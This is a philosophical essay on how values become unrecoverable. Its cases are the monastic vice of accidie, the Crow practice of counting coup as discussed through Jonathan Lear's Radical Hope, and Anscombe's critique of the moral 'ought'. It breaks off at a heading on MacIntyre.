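# How values become unrecoverable when practices, languages and communities disappear

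## What it means for a value to be lost beyond recovery

A value is something people treat as worth pursuing, respecting or protecting, such as courage, hospitality or honor. Some values make sense only within particular practices, words and communities. When these disappear, people can lose the value too, and it is often hard to tell whether anyone could recover it.

Accidie is a small example of a word that has survived even though almost nobody now accuses anyone of what it named. Medieval monks used accidie, also spelled acedia, for a listless indifference to spiritual good, and the Church counted it among the deadly sins. Merriam-Webster now defines acedia as an emotional state of weariness, apathy or restlessness, and labels the deadly-sin sense rare. Its entry for *accidie* gives only "acedia" as the definition, and the one recent example of use, from the Baltimore Sun in 2018, lists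 accidie with nausea and tremor as a side effect, which is not something people blame each other for.

### What the monks meant by accidie

The fullest early descriptions of accidie come from Evagrius of Pontus (345–399), a Christian monk of the Egyptian desert, and his disciple John Cassian (360–435). *A Perspectival Account of Acedia in the Writings of Kierkegaard* (Brandt, Dahm and McAllister, 2020) traces the idea from them to the medieval universities. Evagrius listed accidie among eight "evil thoughts" and called it the most troublesome of them. He pictured it as a demon that besieges the monk through the middle of the day and makes him hate his cell, his work and life itself. *General Audience* (Pope Francis, 2024) quotes a passage in which the monk keeps looking at the window and imagining visitors, yawns over his book, stares at the wall, and finally puts the book under his head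 and goes to sleep.

Cassian saw that acedia could make a monk sleepy, or so restless that he threw himself into any task except the one in front of him. He prescribed courage for the inner trouble and manual work for the outer trouble. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas defined acedia as "sorrow for spiritual good", a definition theologians still use. It means that a person experiences union with God, the greatest good there is, as a burden.

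Accidie is a failing, so the value at stake is its opposite, a glad and steady care for spiritual good. The Greek word behind acedia means lack of care. Latin had plenty of words for ordinary laziness, according to Cabinet (2008), a magazine of art and culture, but Evagrius and his fellow monks wanted a separate word for a deeper condition that mattered in monastic life.

It is unclear why the charge of accidie fell out of use. The Catholic Herald (2025) attributes much of the change to the charge's own success. Annual confession and the new universities of the thirteenth century multiplied accidie's subdivisions until their family trees filled whole pages. As the audience shifted from hermits to lay people, the word narrowed to "sloth", meaning neglect of duties such as Sunday observance, and it barely outlived the sixteenth century. Brandt and his co-authors mention two other possibilities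 without choosing between them. Monastic life itself may have lost prominence, or the medieval theologians may have said all there was to say. In the second case, the later silence in learned books would not be evidence of loss, because people also stop discussing what they take for granted.

### Thick and thin concepts

Philosophers would call accidie a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like cruel, chaste or brave. A thin concept, such as good, right or wrong, evaluates with little description. An abbot who tells a monk "you are doing wrong" condemns him but tells him almost nothing about what he is doing wrong. If the abbot says "this is accidie", the monk learns which failing he has, what it is a failing toward, and that he should stay in his cell and resume his work.

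The English philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that one could keep the description, drop the blame and lose nothing. Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, explains Williams's reason, which is that there may be no purely descriptive concept that picks out the same cases, so a speaker has to grasp the point of the evaluation to know where the word applies. Cassian's restless monk is an example. Cassian warned that he may leave the cloister "under some pious excuse or pretext", and an observer who checked only for yawning and napping would judge him healthy. A second monk on the same road may be doing exactly what he should, and the observer could not tell the two apart without knowing what a monk's day is for.

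The line between thick and thin concepts is less sharp than such examples suggest. Scanlon cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's objection that consent, well-being and privacy all have considerable factual content, yet moral theorists use them constantly. Thick and thin concepts therefore differ in factual content at most by degree. Scanlon prefers another way of distinguishing them, which is more useful here. He takes thin concepts to be abstract and relatively empty, while thick ones get their content from the distinctive character of particular social worlds.

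Thick concepts such as brutality are at risk because they depend on a social context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains Williams's view that a society with a working concept of brutality can know which acts are brutal, and will lose that knowledge if it loses the concept and its social context. Such a loss is not necessarily bad, since, as Scanlon points out, there are plenty of thick concepts nobody should want to use, including those that presuppose racist views.

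### Four kinds of loss

"Lost" covers at least four different conditions. They often arrive together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

People have abandoned a value when they still understand it but no longer hold it. A reader with no religion can follow Aquinas on accidie and see why a monk would dread it, yet never think of accusing a colleague of it. Historians routinely study values they do not hold. *History of Emotional Suffering*, for instance, uses the writings of Evagrius to reconstruct how fourth-century monks felt and thought about accidie from within their own culture, and readers can follow the reconstruction without sharing the monks' faith. Outside the churches, most of what has happened to accidie is probably abandonment.

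Practical impossibility means that no act can any longer count as acting on a value. Desert monks acted on theirs by staying in their cells through the bad hours. Jonathan Zecher, a historian who has studied this literature for years, returned to it during Melbourne's second pandemic lockdown. In Constantinou's *Putting a name to the 'lost emotion' of our distracted age*, he calls lockdown about as close as he can imagine to what the monks went through, except that they had chosen it. Although Zecher understood the monks very well, staying in his house did not amount to keeping a cell. He could not even have had accidie as the monks understood it, since they thought it attacked only solitaries. So someone can understand a value clearly and still be unable to act on it. The same can happen to someone who holds the value as firmly as ever, like a monk whose ruler has closed the monastery, or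 the Crow warriors who could no longer count coup, a way of winning honor in battle.

A value becomes unintelligible when people can no longer see why anyone held it, or can no longer apply its concept to new cases. Part of accidie, or sloth, has become unintelligible even though the books about it survive. The philosopher Rebecca Konyndyk DeYoung quotes a spoof advertisement for sloth that Harper's ran in 1987, whose caption said that if sloth had been the original sin, we would all still be in paradise. The joke works only if sloth means idleness. But half of Cassian's subject is the monk who toils from dawn to dusk at everything except prayer, and someone who had learned the idea only from jokes like this would never apply it to him.

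Finally, a value may be unrecorded, meaning that no text, recording or other lasting account of it exists. Accidie is extremely well recorded. But if Evagrius and Cassian had written nothing, and older monks had simply gone on warning younger ones about the noonday demon, the value would have thrived without a record for as long as the teaching continued. The lack of a record becomes a problem once the last person who could explain the value has died.

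None of the four conditions is enough on its own to make a value unrecoverable. Converts take up values that others abandoned, someone can reopen a monastery, and a patient reader with good books can often work out what once looked senseless. The dangerous cases are combinations, above all when a value has become unintelligible and nobody recorded it.

### Three questions about recovery

A value is unrecoverable if later people could not take it up again from the surviving records, people and institutions. Anyone who claims that a value is unrecoverable needs to specify who would recover it, what they would have to work from, and how much it could change before it counted as a different value.

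A value can be beyond recovery for some people but not for their neighbors. The historian Ute Frevert discusses accidie in a chapter of *Emotions in History* called "Losing emotions", and Constantinou reports that she declared it a "lost emotion". Yet on 14 February 2024 Pope Francis devoted his weekly address to accidie, discussing it in the present tense as one of the capital sins. He recommended "the patience of faith" as a remedy and repeated the old advice to set smaller goals and persevere. He also conceded that many people often don't understand the name, so accidie has to be explained even within the Church. Still, a Catholic who recognized herself in his description could have confessed to it that week. Frevert and Francis can both be right, because accidie may survive in a church after the secular society around it has lost it.

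A great deal of evidence about accidie survives: the treatises of Evagrius and Cassian, Aquinas's analysis, monks who still live in cells, and a Church that still teaches the list of sins. If only the modern dictionary entry were left, nobody could work out from "weariness, apathy, or restlessness" that the feeling was once a fault, that the fault was toward God, or why handwork was supposed to help. The amount and kind of evidence therefore matter as much as whether any survives. New evidence can also turn up. According to the Catholic Herald, the thirteenth-century boom in subdivisions of accidie began partly because scholars had unearthed lost works of psychology such as Aristotle's *Ethics*. A value can therefore be judged unrecoverable only on the basis of the remains people know about, and a later find could overturn that judgment.

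The hardest of the three questions is how much a value can change and still be the same value, and accidie shows why. Zecher would like the word to return to ordinary speech, the way English speakers took up schadenfreude and hygge. He thinks accidie differs from depression, and that people who can name it can share it and feel less alone. His description keeps Cassian's double pattern, in which one either does nothing or is "really busy doing a hundred things except the thing you ought to do". But the article's examples of that thing are a neglected email and the last bit of a tax return, so it is hard to say whether the same value has survived.

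A revival of accidie along Zecher's lines would recover a word and a recognizable state of mind, but they would serve mental well-being, which is a different value from the one Evagrius was defending. There is a case that accidie survived such changes. In a 1923 essay reproduced by the Eighth Day Institute, Aldous Huxley traced it from deadly sin to disease to a lyrical mood that inspired much of modern literature, and he thought the thing itself stayed the same when the Romantics renamed it the *mal du siècle*. The monks' successors had changed it too, since a hermit's despair in his cell is quite different from a parishioner's absence on Sunday. The argument from Aquinas's definition, "sorrow for spiritual good", seems stronger, because both the hermit and the parishioner were failing toward God, and without the spiritual good the definition describes only sorrow.

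No exact threshold separates a changed value from a new one. A rough test is whether the people who take up the revived value would pick out mostly the same cases as the earlier holders, for reasons the earlier holders would have accepted as their own. The tax return example fails this test. Francis's version of accidie passes, even though he is speaking to lay people and remarks that it will remind modern readers of depression.

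A value is unrecoverable when nobody knows what steps would restore it or could recognize having completed them. Two weaker conditions are easy to mistake for this. A value may merely be unpopular. Few people today worry about accidie (spiritual sloth), but anyone who comes to think they should can start at once with the help of teachers and books. Or a change may be hard to undo. Founding a monastery where none has stood for centuries takes money, land and years of training, and the founders may well give up, but they can still list the steps and estimate what they require.

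### Practices, words and communities

Values of this kind depend on a practice, a vocabulary and a community. A practice is a shared pattern of conduct that people teach and learn, such as a monk's routine of prayer, reading and handwork. The philosopher Joseph Raz calls a practice "sustaining" when the conduct fits a value and people engage in it because they believe it worthwhile, though he also holds that a value can outlive its practice. A vocabulary is the set of words people use to identify cases of the value and argue about them. A community is the group whose members teach the value, correct each other's use of it and regard it as their own.

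If the practice ends, later people may be unable to do anything that counts as acting on the value. If the vocabulary is lost, they may be unable to tell cases of the value from similar ones, as when people mistake accidie for laziness. If the community breaks up, there may be nobody left to correct a learner's mistakes, or nobody who wants the value back.

The supports can also substitute for one another. Eighteenth-century English writers had no word for a grand and crippling kind of boredom, so they took *ennui* from French, as Cabinet recounts. A gap in vocabulary is fairly easy to fill while some other community still uses the word. All three supports for accidie survive in some form, on a reduced scale, which is the main reason a person who wanted to recover it could.

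## The Crow and the end of counting coup

The Crow lost the practice behind their highest honor within one lifetime, whereas accidie faded over centuries. The Crow, who also call themselves Apsáalooke, hunted buffalo on the northern Plains and fought neighboring tribes such as the Sioux, and Crow men won honor by counting coup. In 1884, according to the magazine The Point, the United States government confined them to a reservation, where the authorities outlawed tribal warfare. Their chief Plenty Coups told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white writer, in the late 1920s, but would not go past the disappearance of the buffalo. He said this loss had left his people in a despair they could not shake off, and that "after this nothing happened."

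The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear wrote *Radical Hope* (2006) about what those last four words could mean. He answers that a people can survive and still lose the possibility of doing what they most admire.

### What counted as a coup

Lear builds his account around the planting of the coup-stick. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in his 2007 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, writes that a warrior facing the enemy planted the stick in the ground and from then on had to hold that spot or die there. Lear explains that a nomadic tribe following the herds had no fixed border, so it needed some way to make rivals recognize its claim to the animals wherever it was. An enemy who stopped at the stick had recognized the claim.

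Most other descriptions of counting coup center on a touch. Linderman's own definition, quoted in Time's review of his book, lists several ways to do it. A warrior could strike an armed and fighting enemy with his coup-stick, whip or bow before otherwise harming him. He could also take a living enemy's weapons, strike the first enemy to fall in a battle, hit the enemy's breastworks under fire, or steal a horse tied to a lodge in the enemy's camp. The list doesn't include planting a stick, though it ends in "etc." and so is incomplete. The word's origin also suggests physical contact. *Coup* is French for a blow, and according to a text on the Blackfoot reprinted by Access Genealogy, trappers used it to translate an Indian phrase meaning "to strike the enemy", which referred to literally hitting an individual.

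Joe Medicine Crow (1913–2016), the Crow tribal historian, described how a Crow warrior could earn a war deed in Wisdom of the Elders' *Joseph Medicine Crow*. An enemy warrior has fallen from his horse between the two sides. His companions know the Crow will come for him and use him as bait, and he may have a loaded rifle. The first Crow to ride up, touch him with a coup-stick or a whip and ride away earns the deed. "Don't hurt him, just go back," Medicine Crow said. The honor was for taking the risk and did not require killing. Among the Blackfoot, enemies of the Crow, touching an enemy or capturing his gun ranked above killing him, according to Access Genealogy's *Social Distinction Amongst Plains Indians*.

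The planted staff did exist. Edward Curtis photographed a Crow warrior holding one around 1905, and according to the caption to Curtis's *Apsaroke war group*, the curved staff belonged to one of the tribe's military societies. At the crisis of a fight, the bearer planted it and pledged not to retreat behind it. A coup-stick could also record a warrior's deeds. In another Curtis portrait, reproduced by USC (2018), three fox-tails hang from a chief's coup-stick to show that he had struck the first coup in three encounters. So Lear seems to have given a duty of certain staff-bearers the central place that most sources give to touching an enemy. He knew that other deeds counted, since The Point reports that his first chapter mentions striking enemies, taking weapons and stealing horses.

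The mistake, if it is one, does little harm to his main argument, because every deed on the list needs an enemy who is fighting back, and the Crow would soon have none. It does weaken the explanation in terms of boundaries, which fits badly with creeping into someone else's camp to cut loose a horse. It also affects whether anyone could count coup again, since a warrior can touch or disarm an enemy in any war where the two sides come close enough, but can't defend a moving claim to buffalo once the buffalo have gone.

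### War in the rest of Crow life

To become a chief, a Crow man had to touch an enemy, take a weapon in hand-to-hand combat, capture a horse from inside a guarded camp, and lead a war party. Medicine Crow said that the best horses stood beside their owners' lodges, each with a rope running from its neck into the tipi and around the sleeping owner's arm. Once a warrior had done enough, a council of retired chiefs chose him to lead a war party. Medicine Crow also said that "chief" is a white man's word, and that the Crow called such men "good men".

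Boys trained for this early. As a child Plenty Coups learned from his elders to steal meat from his own village, so that he could later steal horses from an enemy's. His Crow name, Aleek-chea-ahoosh, means "Many Achievements".

War shaped the lives of Crow people who never fought. Taylor quotes the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow about a century before Taylor's review and wrote that war concerned everyone "from cradle to grave". Girls as well as boys were named after a famous man's exploit. Women danced wearing scalps and shared in the honor of their husbands' deeds, and nothing prompted a revenge party more reliably than a mother mourning her son. People prayed mainly for success in war, the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge, and in theory every raid began with a dream or vision. Food also depended on war, because a tribe that could not fight could not keep its hunting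 grounds.

The warrior life that ended in the 1880s was partly a recent development. Medicine Crow says that fighting between the tribes grew as the Crow acquired horses and the white man's guns, so the newcomers who ended that way of life had also helped to expand it.

### How "nothing happened" could be true

Taken literally, Plenty Coups's sentence is false. During his almost fifty years on the reservation, according to EBSCO's *Plenty Coups*, he moved from a tipi to a log farmhouse, opened a general store, and encouraged young Crow men to enlist in the First World War. In 1921 he attended the ceremony dedicating the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier as the representative of every Indian tribe in the country. According to the American Historical Association, a Crow leader named Wraps-his-Tail led about 200 people in an armed demonstration against reservation conditions in 1887 and was the only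 one to die in it.

Lear asks what would have to be the case for Plenty Coups's statement to be true. He sets aside the obvious alternative, that Plenty Coups was describing depression, because it lets the listener decide what really happened and then treat the speaker's words as a symptom.

In Lear's account, Crow life had been organized around hunting and war, and both had ended. In the old days a warrior could try to count coup and fail, and people can still attempt an act that a government forbids. On the reservation, the Crow could no longer even attempt to count coup. Lear writes that once the world of intertribal warfare breaks down, "nothing can count as counting coups". A young man could still slip into a neighboring tribe's camp and cut loose a horse, but that would have been theft, and the local police would have dealt with it. The movements that had once made up a brave act were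 now, in Lear's words, "a somewhat pathetic expression of nostalgia".

If a life goes well or badly according to deeds such as counting coup, and those deeds are no longer possible, there is nothing more to tell about that life. Lear concludes that the Crow "lost the concepts with which they would construct a narrative". The confusion spread from coups to everything connected with them, including what it meant to be brave or to be a chief. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman about raising her children on the reservation: "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

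Lear overstates this last step. Plenty Coups must have kept the concepts he needed for the first part of his life, since he used them to tell Linderman about it. He had no new deeds to apply them to, but that is a smaller loss than that of the concepts themselves. Grief may also explain more than Lear allows. In the fuller wording in Museum of Dreams' *The Chickadee Dream*, Plenty Coups added that there was little singing anywhere. The two explanations are compatible, since people might well grieve because nothing they did seemed to count.

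"I don't know what he really meant," Lear says of Plenty Coups in an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*. Lear was asking what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was trying to say something true. Webb (2025), in *Radical hope and anti-anti-utopianism in the post-apocalyptic academy*, notes that Lear cares less about what happened to the Crow than about how anyone should face such a collapse. Lear's book makes a strong case that this kind of loss is possible, but a historian would need many more witnesses like Pretty Shield to show that the Crow went through it.

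### The restaurant with no buffalo

Lear explains the kind of impossibility he has in mind with two versions of a story about ordering lunch. In the first, a woman goes to her favorite restaurant and asks for her regular buffalo burger. The waiter tells her that she ate the last one a week ago and there are no more buffalo. In the second, people no longer have restaurants. She could still sit at a table and say the same words to a stranger, but "no act could any longer count as ordering".

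A Crow warrior in a quiet year was like the customer in the first version, because he could count coup in the next war, but on the reservation he was like the customer in the second.

In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009), written with Sean Kelly, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argues that the example hides the more important difference, because both versions describe something impossible rather than unintelligible. The woman can miss buffalo burgers in the first version and restaurants in the second, which she could not do if they no longer made sense to her. For buffalo burgers to become unintelligible, Dreyfus says, she would have to build her life around them and then become a crusading vegetarian who finds it inconceivable that anyone should want one. He compares this to falling out of love and no longer understanding what the attraction was, whereas a bereaved lover still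 wants the other person back.

Dreyfus calls the first condition cultural devastation and the second cultural collapse, and he thinks Lear wavers between them. He asks whether Plenty Coups, when he buried his coup-stick in the grave of the Unknown Soldier, was saying that a life of heroic fighting was no longer possible, or that he could no longer see why anyone would fight over territory and scalp people.

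The evidence favors the first answer. Plenty Coups had urged young men to join the army only a few years earlier, and in the late 1920s he was still telling Linderman about his raids on the Lakota. He is unlikely to have done either if he found fighting incomprehensible.

Lear (2009) argues in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* that the threat was to practical intelligibility, and that people overlook this because they tend to frame the problem in terms of theoretical reason. Someone can understand an act without being able to make sense of it as something to do. Plenty Coups could explain what a coup was and why men risked their lives for one, but when he woke up on the reservation and wondered how to spend the day, counting coup could not be the answer. The woman without restaurants is in the same position. She remembers exactly what ordering was, but she can no longer decide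 about lunch by saying "I'll order the buffalo."

This reply answers part of the objection. Lacking the means to do something is different from having nothing left that would count as trying, and Dreyfus uses "impossible" for both. But the reply does not support the stronger claim that the Crow lost their concepts. What Lear calls a breakdown in practical intelligibility is practical impossibility, and Dreyfus is right that a value can become unintelligible in a further sense.

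His own examples of that further sense are shaky, though. A vegetarian who used to love burgers usually remembers why, and many people who have fallen out of love can say what they once saw in the other person. These look more like abandoned values than unintelligible ones. Unintelligibility is probably more of a danger for grandchildren, who never held the value. The dispute matters for recovery because people who still understand a value can teach it, even if they can't act on it themselves.

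### Why the Crow were so exposed

Taylor argues that people in modern societies find this kind of loss hard to imagine because their lives are divided into separate parts. He pictures a champion soccer player whose sport suddenly shuts down. She can no longer do what matters most to her, but she can still be a wife, earn money or join a church, and succeed at those things without soccer. An ex-warrior on the reservation had fewer such alternatives. He probably had a wife and children, but Taylor asks what it means to be a father if you cannot hand on the skills of a warrior.

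On this view, how vulnerable a society is to losing an activity depends on how many of its other activities get their point from it. Taylor sees milder versions of the same damage in the mining villages of Wales and West Virginia. The general claim is plausible, but he offers no systematic comparison of societies and relies on Lowie's description of the Crow. Connections between activities can also help a society adapt. Because the Crow connected dreams with war, hunting and public decisions, a dream had enough authority to justify a new way of life.

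In *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, the philosopher Nancy Sherman (2009) reads Lear's book as a study of a people's character, told in the first person, about what counts as good living "for us". She draws on Aristotle's idea of the *phronimos*, a person of practical wisdom whose conduct shows others how to live, and on Ludwig Wittgenstein's questions about what it is to go on. She asks what it would mean for a nation to go on, and how it could, when the concepts it lived by are gone. The question is awkward for Lear because, if the old standards had failed and no new ones existed, it is hard to see what could make Plenty Coups's leadership wise.

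### Radical hope and a thinner courage

Lear's answer begins with a dream that Plenty Coups brought back from the wilderness, where the Crow customarily went to seek dreams. The chickadee had a central role in it, and elders interpreted it for the community. According to The Christian Century, an elder named Yellow Bear said that the buffalo would go away forever and white people would take over the country, but that the Crow might keep their lands if they listened as the chickadee does.

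Lear calls the hope radical because the dream did not tell them what a good Crow life would look like without buffalo. People can ordinarily describe what they hope for, such as rain or victory, but radical hope is for a good they do not yet have the concepts to understand. Taylor accepts that such hope is possible, but he is less certain that anyone could sustain it without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience. Plenty Coups had such a faith, since the Crow believed God protected them.

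Acting on the hope took courage, but the old concept of courage was of little use because it was thick, full of detail about how to behave in front of an armed enemy. Lear argues that Plenty Coups needed a thinner one. He keeps Aristotle's idea that courage lies between cowardice and rashness, but no longer ties it to battle. In his account, people always pursue goods they only partly understand and may be badly wrong about, and courage is the steadiness to act well under that risk. The coward is afraid to look at what is happening, and the rash person finds relief in an outburst.

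By this standard, Lear can call it courageous to lead the tribe into farming and to ally with the United States against the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho. Plenty Coups said the Crow chose the alliance because it was the only course that might save their country, not out of love for the white man. He sent young people to universities so that white people could not use their knowledge to oppress the Crow, and he led delegations to Washington that kept large territories for the tribe.

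The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought cooperation with the government was dishonorable. Lear declines to choose between him and Plenty Coups, while Taylor thinks the book shows Plenty Coups to have been more rooted in reality. The land Plenty Coups helped to keep is some evidence of good judgment. But Lear's thinner concept of courage does not really refute Sitting Bull. It replaces the older standard, by which cooperation could still look like giving in, without showing that the standard was wrong.

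A virtue that no longer depends on any particular setting can survive the loss of every setting, which is what the Crow needed. For the same reason, little about it is distinctively Crow. A warrior of 1860 would have recognized riding up to a fallen enemy as brave, but not a lobbying trip to Washington. Radical hope explains how a people can live well after losing a value, but it does not by itself bring the value back.

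### Joe Medicine Crow's war

Lear's strongest claim is that nothing could count as a coup once the tribes stopped fighting each other. The best evidence against it is Joe Medicine Crow, who was born almost thirty years after the Crow moved to the reservation. He came from a long line of war chiefs, and when he enlisted in the Second World War he turned down a commission because a warrior must first prove himself in battle. *Remembering Joseph Medicine Crow*, in American Indian magazine, reports that he later told a friend that refusing it was the worst mistake he ever made, since the US Army did not follow Crow principles.

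In Germany, Joe Medicine Crow came around a corner and met a young German soldier face to face, touched him and took his weapon. He also led a successful war party and took about fifty horses from a group of SS men, singing a Crow honor song as he rode off. At home he recited his deeds to his relatives, and the Crow gave him the name High Bird. In a teachers' summary of his memoir, the Montana Office of Public Instruction says he had counted the four coups and could become a chief, although the time for counting coup "in the traditional sense" was past.

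Medicine Crow's deeds in Germany closely match the list he himself gave, but the circumstances were different. No council of retired chiefs chose him to lead, and no Crow hunting ground was at stake. The German soldier presumably had no idea that a touch could be an honor to the man who gave it. Whether Medicine Crow counted coup depends on what is essential to the practice. Lear thinks it is planting a stick to defend a boundary, which would make what happened in Germany a fine imitation. Medicine Crow did count coup if the essential element is a dangerous touch that one's own people recognize.

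The sources better support the second view, which Medicine Crow's relatives apparently shared, so Lear's claim is too strong. Intertribal war had ended, but Medicine Crow fought enemies in a different war, and Crow people at home could still judge his deeds. Only about sixty years had passed, and the grandfather who raised him belonged to a generation that remembered the old life. After a longer gap, perhaps nobody could have told a war deed from a soldier's anecdote.

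The recovery was also narrow. Few soldiers since 1945 have had the chance to steal an enemy's horse, and Brian Bull, the Nez Perce journalist who interviewed Medicine Crow, remarks that air strikes and land mines leave little opportunity for counting coup. This is closer to the restaurant that has run out of buffalo than to a world without restaurants, because the Crow could still recognize the deed even though the opportunities to perform it had almost disappeared.

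### "You have counted coups today"

Lear gives the fullest account of how Crow readers received *Radical Hope*. Little Bighorn College, the tribal college, invited him to speak, and less than thirty seconds into his talk an elder raised his hand and asked, "Who are your people?" Lear answered that he was Jewish and that his ancestors had been escaping Europe at about the time the Crow were moving to the reservation. The audience then wanted to know how the Jews had survived. By his account, they were unsure whether the Crow would exist in fifty years and were more interested in practical advice than in his interpretation of their chief.

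The elder's question is relevant to a criticism of Lear's later lectures. The Blog of the APA's *Great Humanists Care about the People Facing Them* (2022) argues that Lear puts too much weight on practical reasoning in explaining how cultures endure, and too little on relationships. The post opens with a remark by the Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith that scholarship has to show love for each other, and "not just a love for an idea". Crow writers have also discussed Plenty Coups independently of Lear. Phenocia Bauerle and Barney Old Coyote Jr. introduced a new edition of Linderman's book, which Charter Books' *Plenty-coups* describes as addressing the chief's importance to the Crow in the twenty-first century. The Crow, for whom he is still important, have kept more of their story than "nothing happened" suggests.

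Lear's friendships with Crow people led to an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, *Apsáalooke Women and Warriors*. Nina Sanders, the museum's first Crow curator of an exhibition, organized it and included work by contemporary Crow artists along with older objects. Lear watched her struggle for a year over how to design the show and who would control it. About seventy Crow people came to Chicago for the celebration, which ended with a parade and a ceremony on a university lawn, where a tribal leader told Sanders, "You have counted coups today."

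Lear took this as the old concept "being brought back to a new life". He says that Sanders is a warrior and did count coups, but that Plenty Coups, in the warrior culture he was leaving, could not have thought of her achievement that way.

That concession makes it hard to call this the same value. Earlier holders would not have picked out a museum exhibition as an example of it, though the reasons for honoring Sanders are closer to theirs. She went into an institution that held her people's belongings and made it accept Crow control over how to show them, and other Crow people declared the honor in public. If a coup is an act that forces an opponent to recognize a boundary, as Lear holds, this is a fairly natural extension. On the account that begins with touching an armed man who may shoot, it is a metaphor, although a good one. The case for continuity is therefore strongest on Lear's reading,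 which has the least support in the older sources.

The Crow have probably made a new value out of an old one. The new value keeps the name, the admiration for boldness against an opponent and the custom of public recognition, but leaves out the physical danger and the enemy warrior. A Crow leader has a much better claim than an outside philosopher to say how the word should develop, and may be the only judge of Sherman's question about what it means to go on. Still, the evidence is one remark made on a day of celebration and reported by Lear, who had helped bring about the exhibition. It would be stronger if Crow people regularly used the phrase for achievements like hers when Lear was not there.

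## Moral words that outlive their setting

When a Crow leader told Nina Sanders that she had counted coups, he was applying an old phrase to something new, and the people listening could tell. A word can also lose its setting without its users noticing. Some philosophers think this has happened to the most ordinary words of moral criticism in English, including "ought" and "wrong". If they are right, people can lose a value and keep talking as if they held it, which makes the loss hard to detect.

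Philosophers have described two ways this decay could happen. In one, the belief or institution behind a word disappears, but people keep the word. In the other, people examine a concept they had taken for granted and find they can no longer use it in earnest.

### Anscombe on "ought" without a lawgiver

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), argued that people should stop using the moral "ought" if they could. She objected to the emphatic "ought" used to pass an absolute verdict on an action, as a jury does when it finds someone guilty. She accepted the everyday "ought", as in saying that machinery ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil, and thought one could say in much the same sense that a man ought not to cheat his grocer.

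Aristotle could call a man a scoundrel or an act unjust, but according to Anscombe he had no blanket term for everything illicit. She traces the change to Christianity, which took the idea of ethics as law from the Torah. The Greek verb for missing the mark came to mean sinning. The Latin *peccatum* was even easier to adapt, because speakers already associated it with *culpa*, a legal word for guilt. "Ought" also acquired the sense of being bound by law. People later gave up the belief in divine law but kept the feeling of being bound.

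Anscombe compares the moral use of "ought" to the continued use of "criminal" in a country that has abolished and forgotten criminal law and the courts. A philosopher like David Hume, arriving there, might conclude that a special sentiment gave the word its meaning. She thinks Hume made this mistake about obligation, and that "ought" now has "mere mesmeric force".

Her argument rests on four claims:

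1. To say that someone morally ought to do something is to say that they are bound to do it, as a law binds.
2. "Ought" acquired this sense from belief in divine law.
3. Most of the philosophers who use it no longer hold that belief, and nothing else supplies the law.
4. A word that needed such a belief to make sense makes none without it.

Anscombe considers possible sources of moral law besides God and rejects each one. The norms of a society may be vile. Legislating for oneself, as Immanuel Kant proposed, is like calling each personal decision a vote that passed by one to nil. People who took nature as their guide might eat the weaker. A contract binds only those who know they have entered it. The human virtues do provide a standard, but only in the sense that the normal number of teeth is a standard, and that isn't a law.

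Anscombe's history of the word "ought" is more vulnerable. Charles Pigden argues in *Anscombe on 'Ought'* that if the word drew its sense from God's commands, believers should have treated "God commands it" and "it is obligatory" as roughly the same thought. A line of British moralists in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries distinguished the two. Ralph Cudworth, a clergyman and professor of Hebrew, found the difference so obvious that he used it as a premise, and he and his successors held that people should obey God because it is already right to do so. Anscombe might reply that the word came from divine law and later became independent of it. But then it was already independent while nearly everyone still believed in God, and Pigden sees no reason why it should lose its meaning when they stopped.

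He is also scathing about her dates. Anscombe says that Protestants had substantially given up divine law at the Reformation, which would mean that only a relic of it was left by Hume's time in the eighteenth century. But Richard Price, a dissenting minister of that time, interrupted a work of moral philosophy with pages of sermonizing on the duty to obey God.

Pigden's main counterexample is Cicero, who died before Christianity began. *On Duties* sets out what a person must do simply as a human being, and its word *turpe* comes close to "morally wrong". Cicero even says that the gods' anger is irrelevant, since they don't get angry. The example is less decisive than Pigden thinks. Cicero took much of his ethics from the Stoics, and Anscombe says the Stoics had a law conception of ethics without the Bible. Pigden excludes them by defining divine law more narrowly than she does, as commands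 backed by rewards and penalties. A speaker in Cicero's own *Republic* also describes a universal law with God as its author. Cicero's example shows that the idea of duty didn't need Christianity, but the idea may still have needed a divine law.

### Senseless, or a new sense?

Even if Anscombe were right about the history, "ought" might have gained a new meaning since. "Goodbye" began as "God be with you", and atheists say it without confusion. She could fairly answer that people who say "you ought", unlike people who say "goodbye", still claim the authority to bind someone.

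Anscombe's own example, the word "criminal", is a better test. In a country that had forgotten its courts, people might still call murderers and thieves criminals. They might refuse to lend them money, correct a child who called a left-handed neighbor a criminal, and argue about whether the word fit a man who stole bread for his family. "Criminal" would then have a good sense, though not the old one, since nobody would be accusing anyone of breaking a statute. But someone who insisted that criminals must be "sentenced", with no idea what sentencing was, would be talking the kind of nonsense Anscombe describes.

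The modern "ought" seems to be a mixture of the two. Secular speakers agree on many cases, give reasons and sometimes change their minds, so the word has some content when they use it. But many of them cannot explain why a moral demand should bind someone who doesn't care about it. Anscombe's argument is strong as a criticism of this missing explanation, but much weaker as a proof that the word is empty.

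Conant (1996), in *Nietzsche, Kierkegaard and Anscombe on Moral Unintelligibility*, argues that when Anscombe calls a concept unintelligible, she means that people use it outside the conditions that allow it to make sense. She understands those conditions very well, so Conant thinks it misses her point to object that the concept must be at least minimally intelligible if she can tell her readers which one she means. He also distinguishes her from Ivan Karamazov, the Dostoevsky character who concludes that without God everything is permitted. Anscombe thinks anyone can see that it is unjust to punish a man in court for something he is known not to have done, and that no expected benefit could make it just.

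That is why Anscombe wanted people to replace the thin concept "morally wrong" with thick ones such as "untruthful", "unchaste" and "unjust". So the loss she describes is recoverable. Anyone who reads Aristotle can take up his way of talking, though Anscombe admits that philosophers still lack a good account of what a virtue is. The legal "ought" is also available to anyone who comes to believe in divine law, as many Jews and Christians still do.

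### MacIntyre's catastrophe

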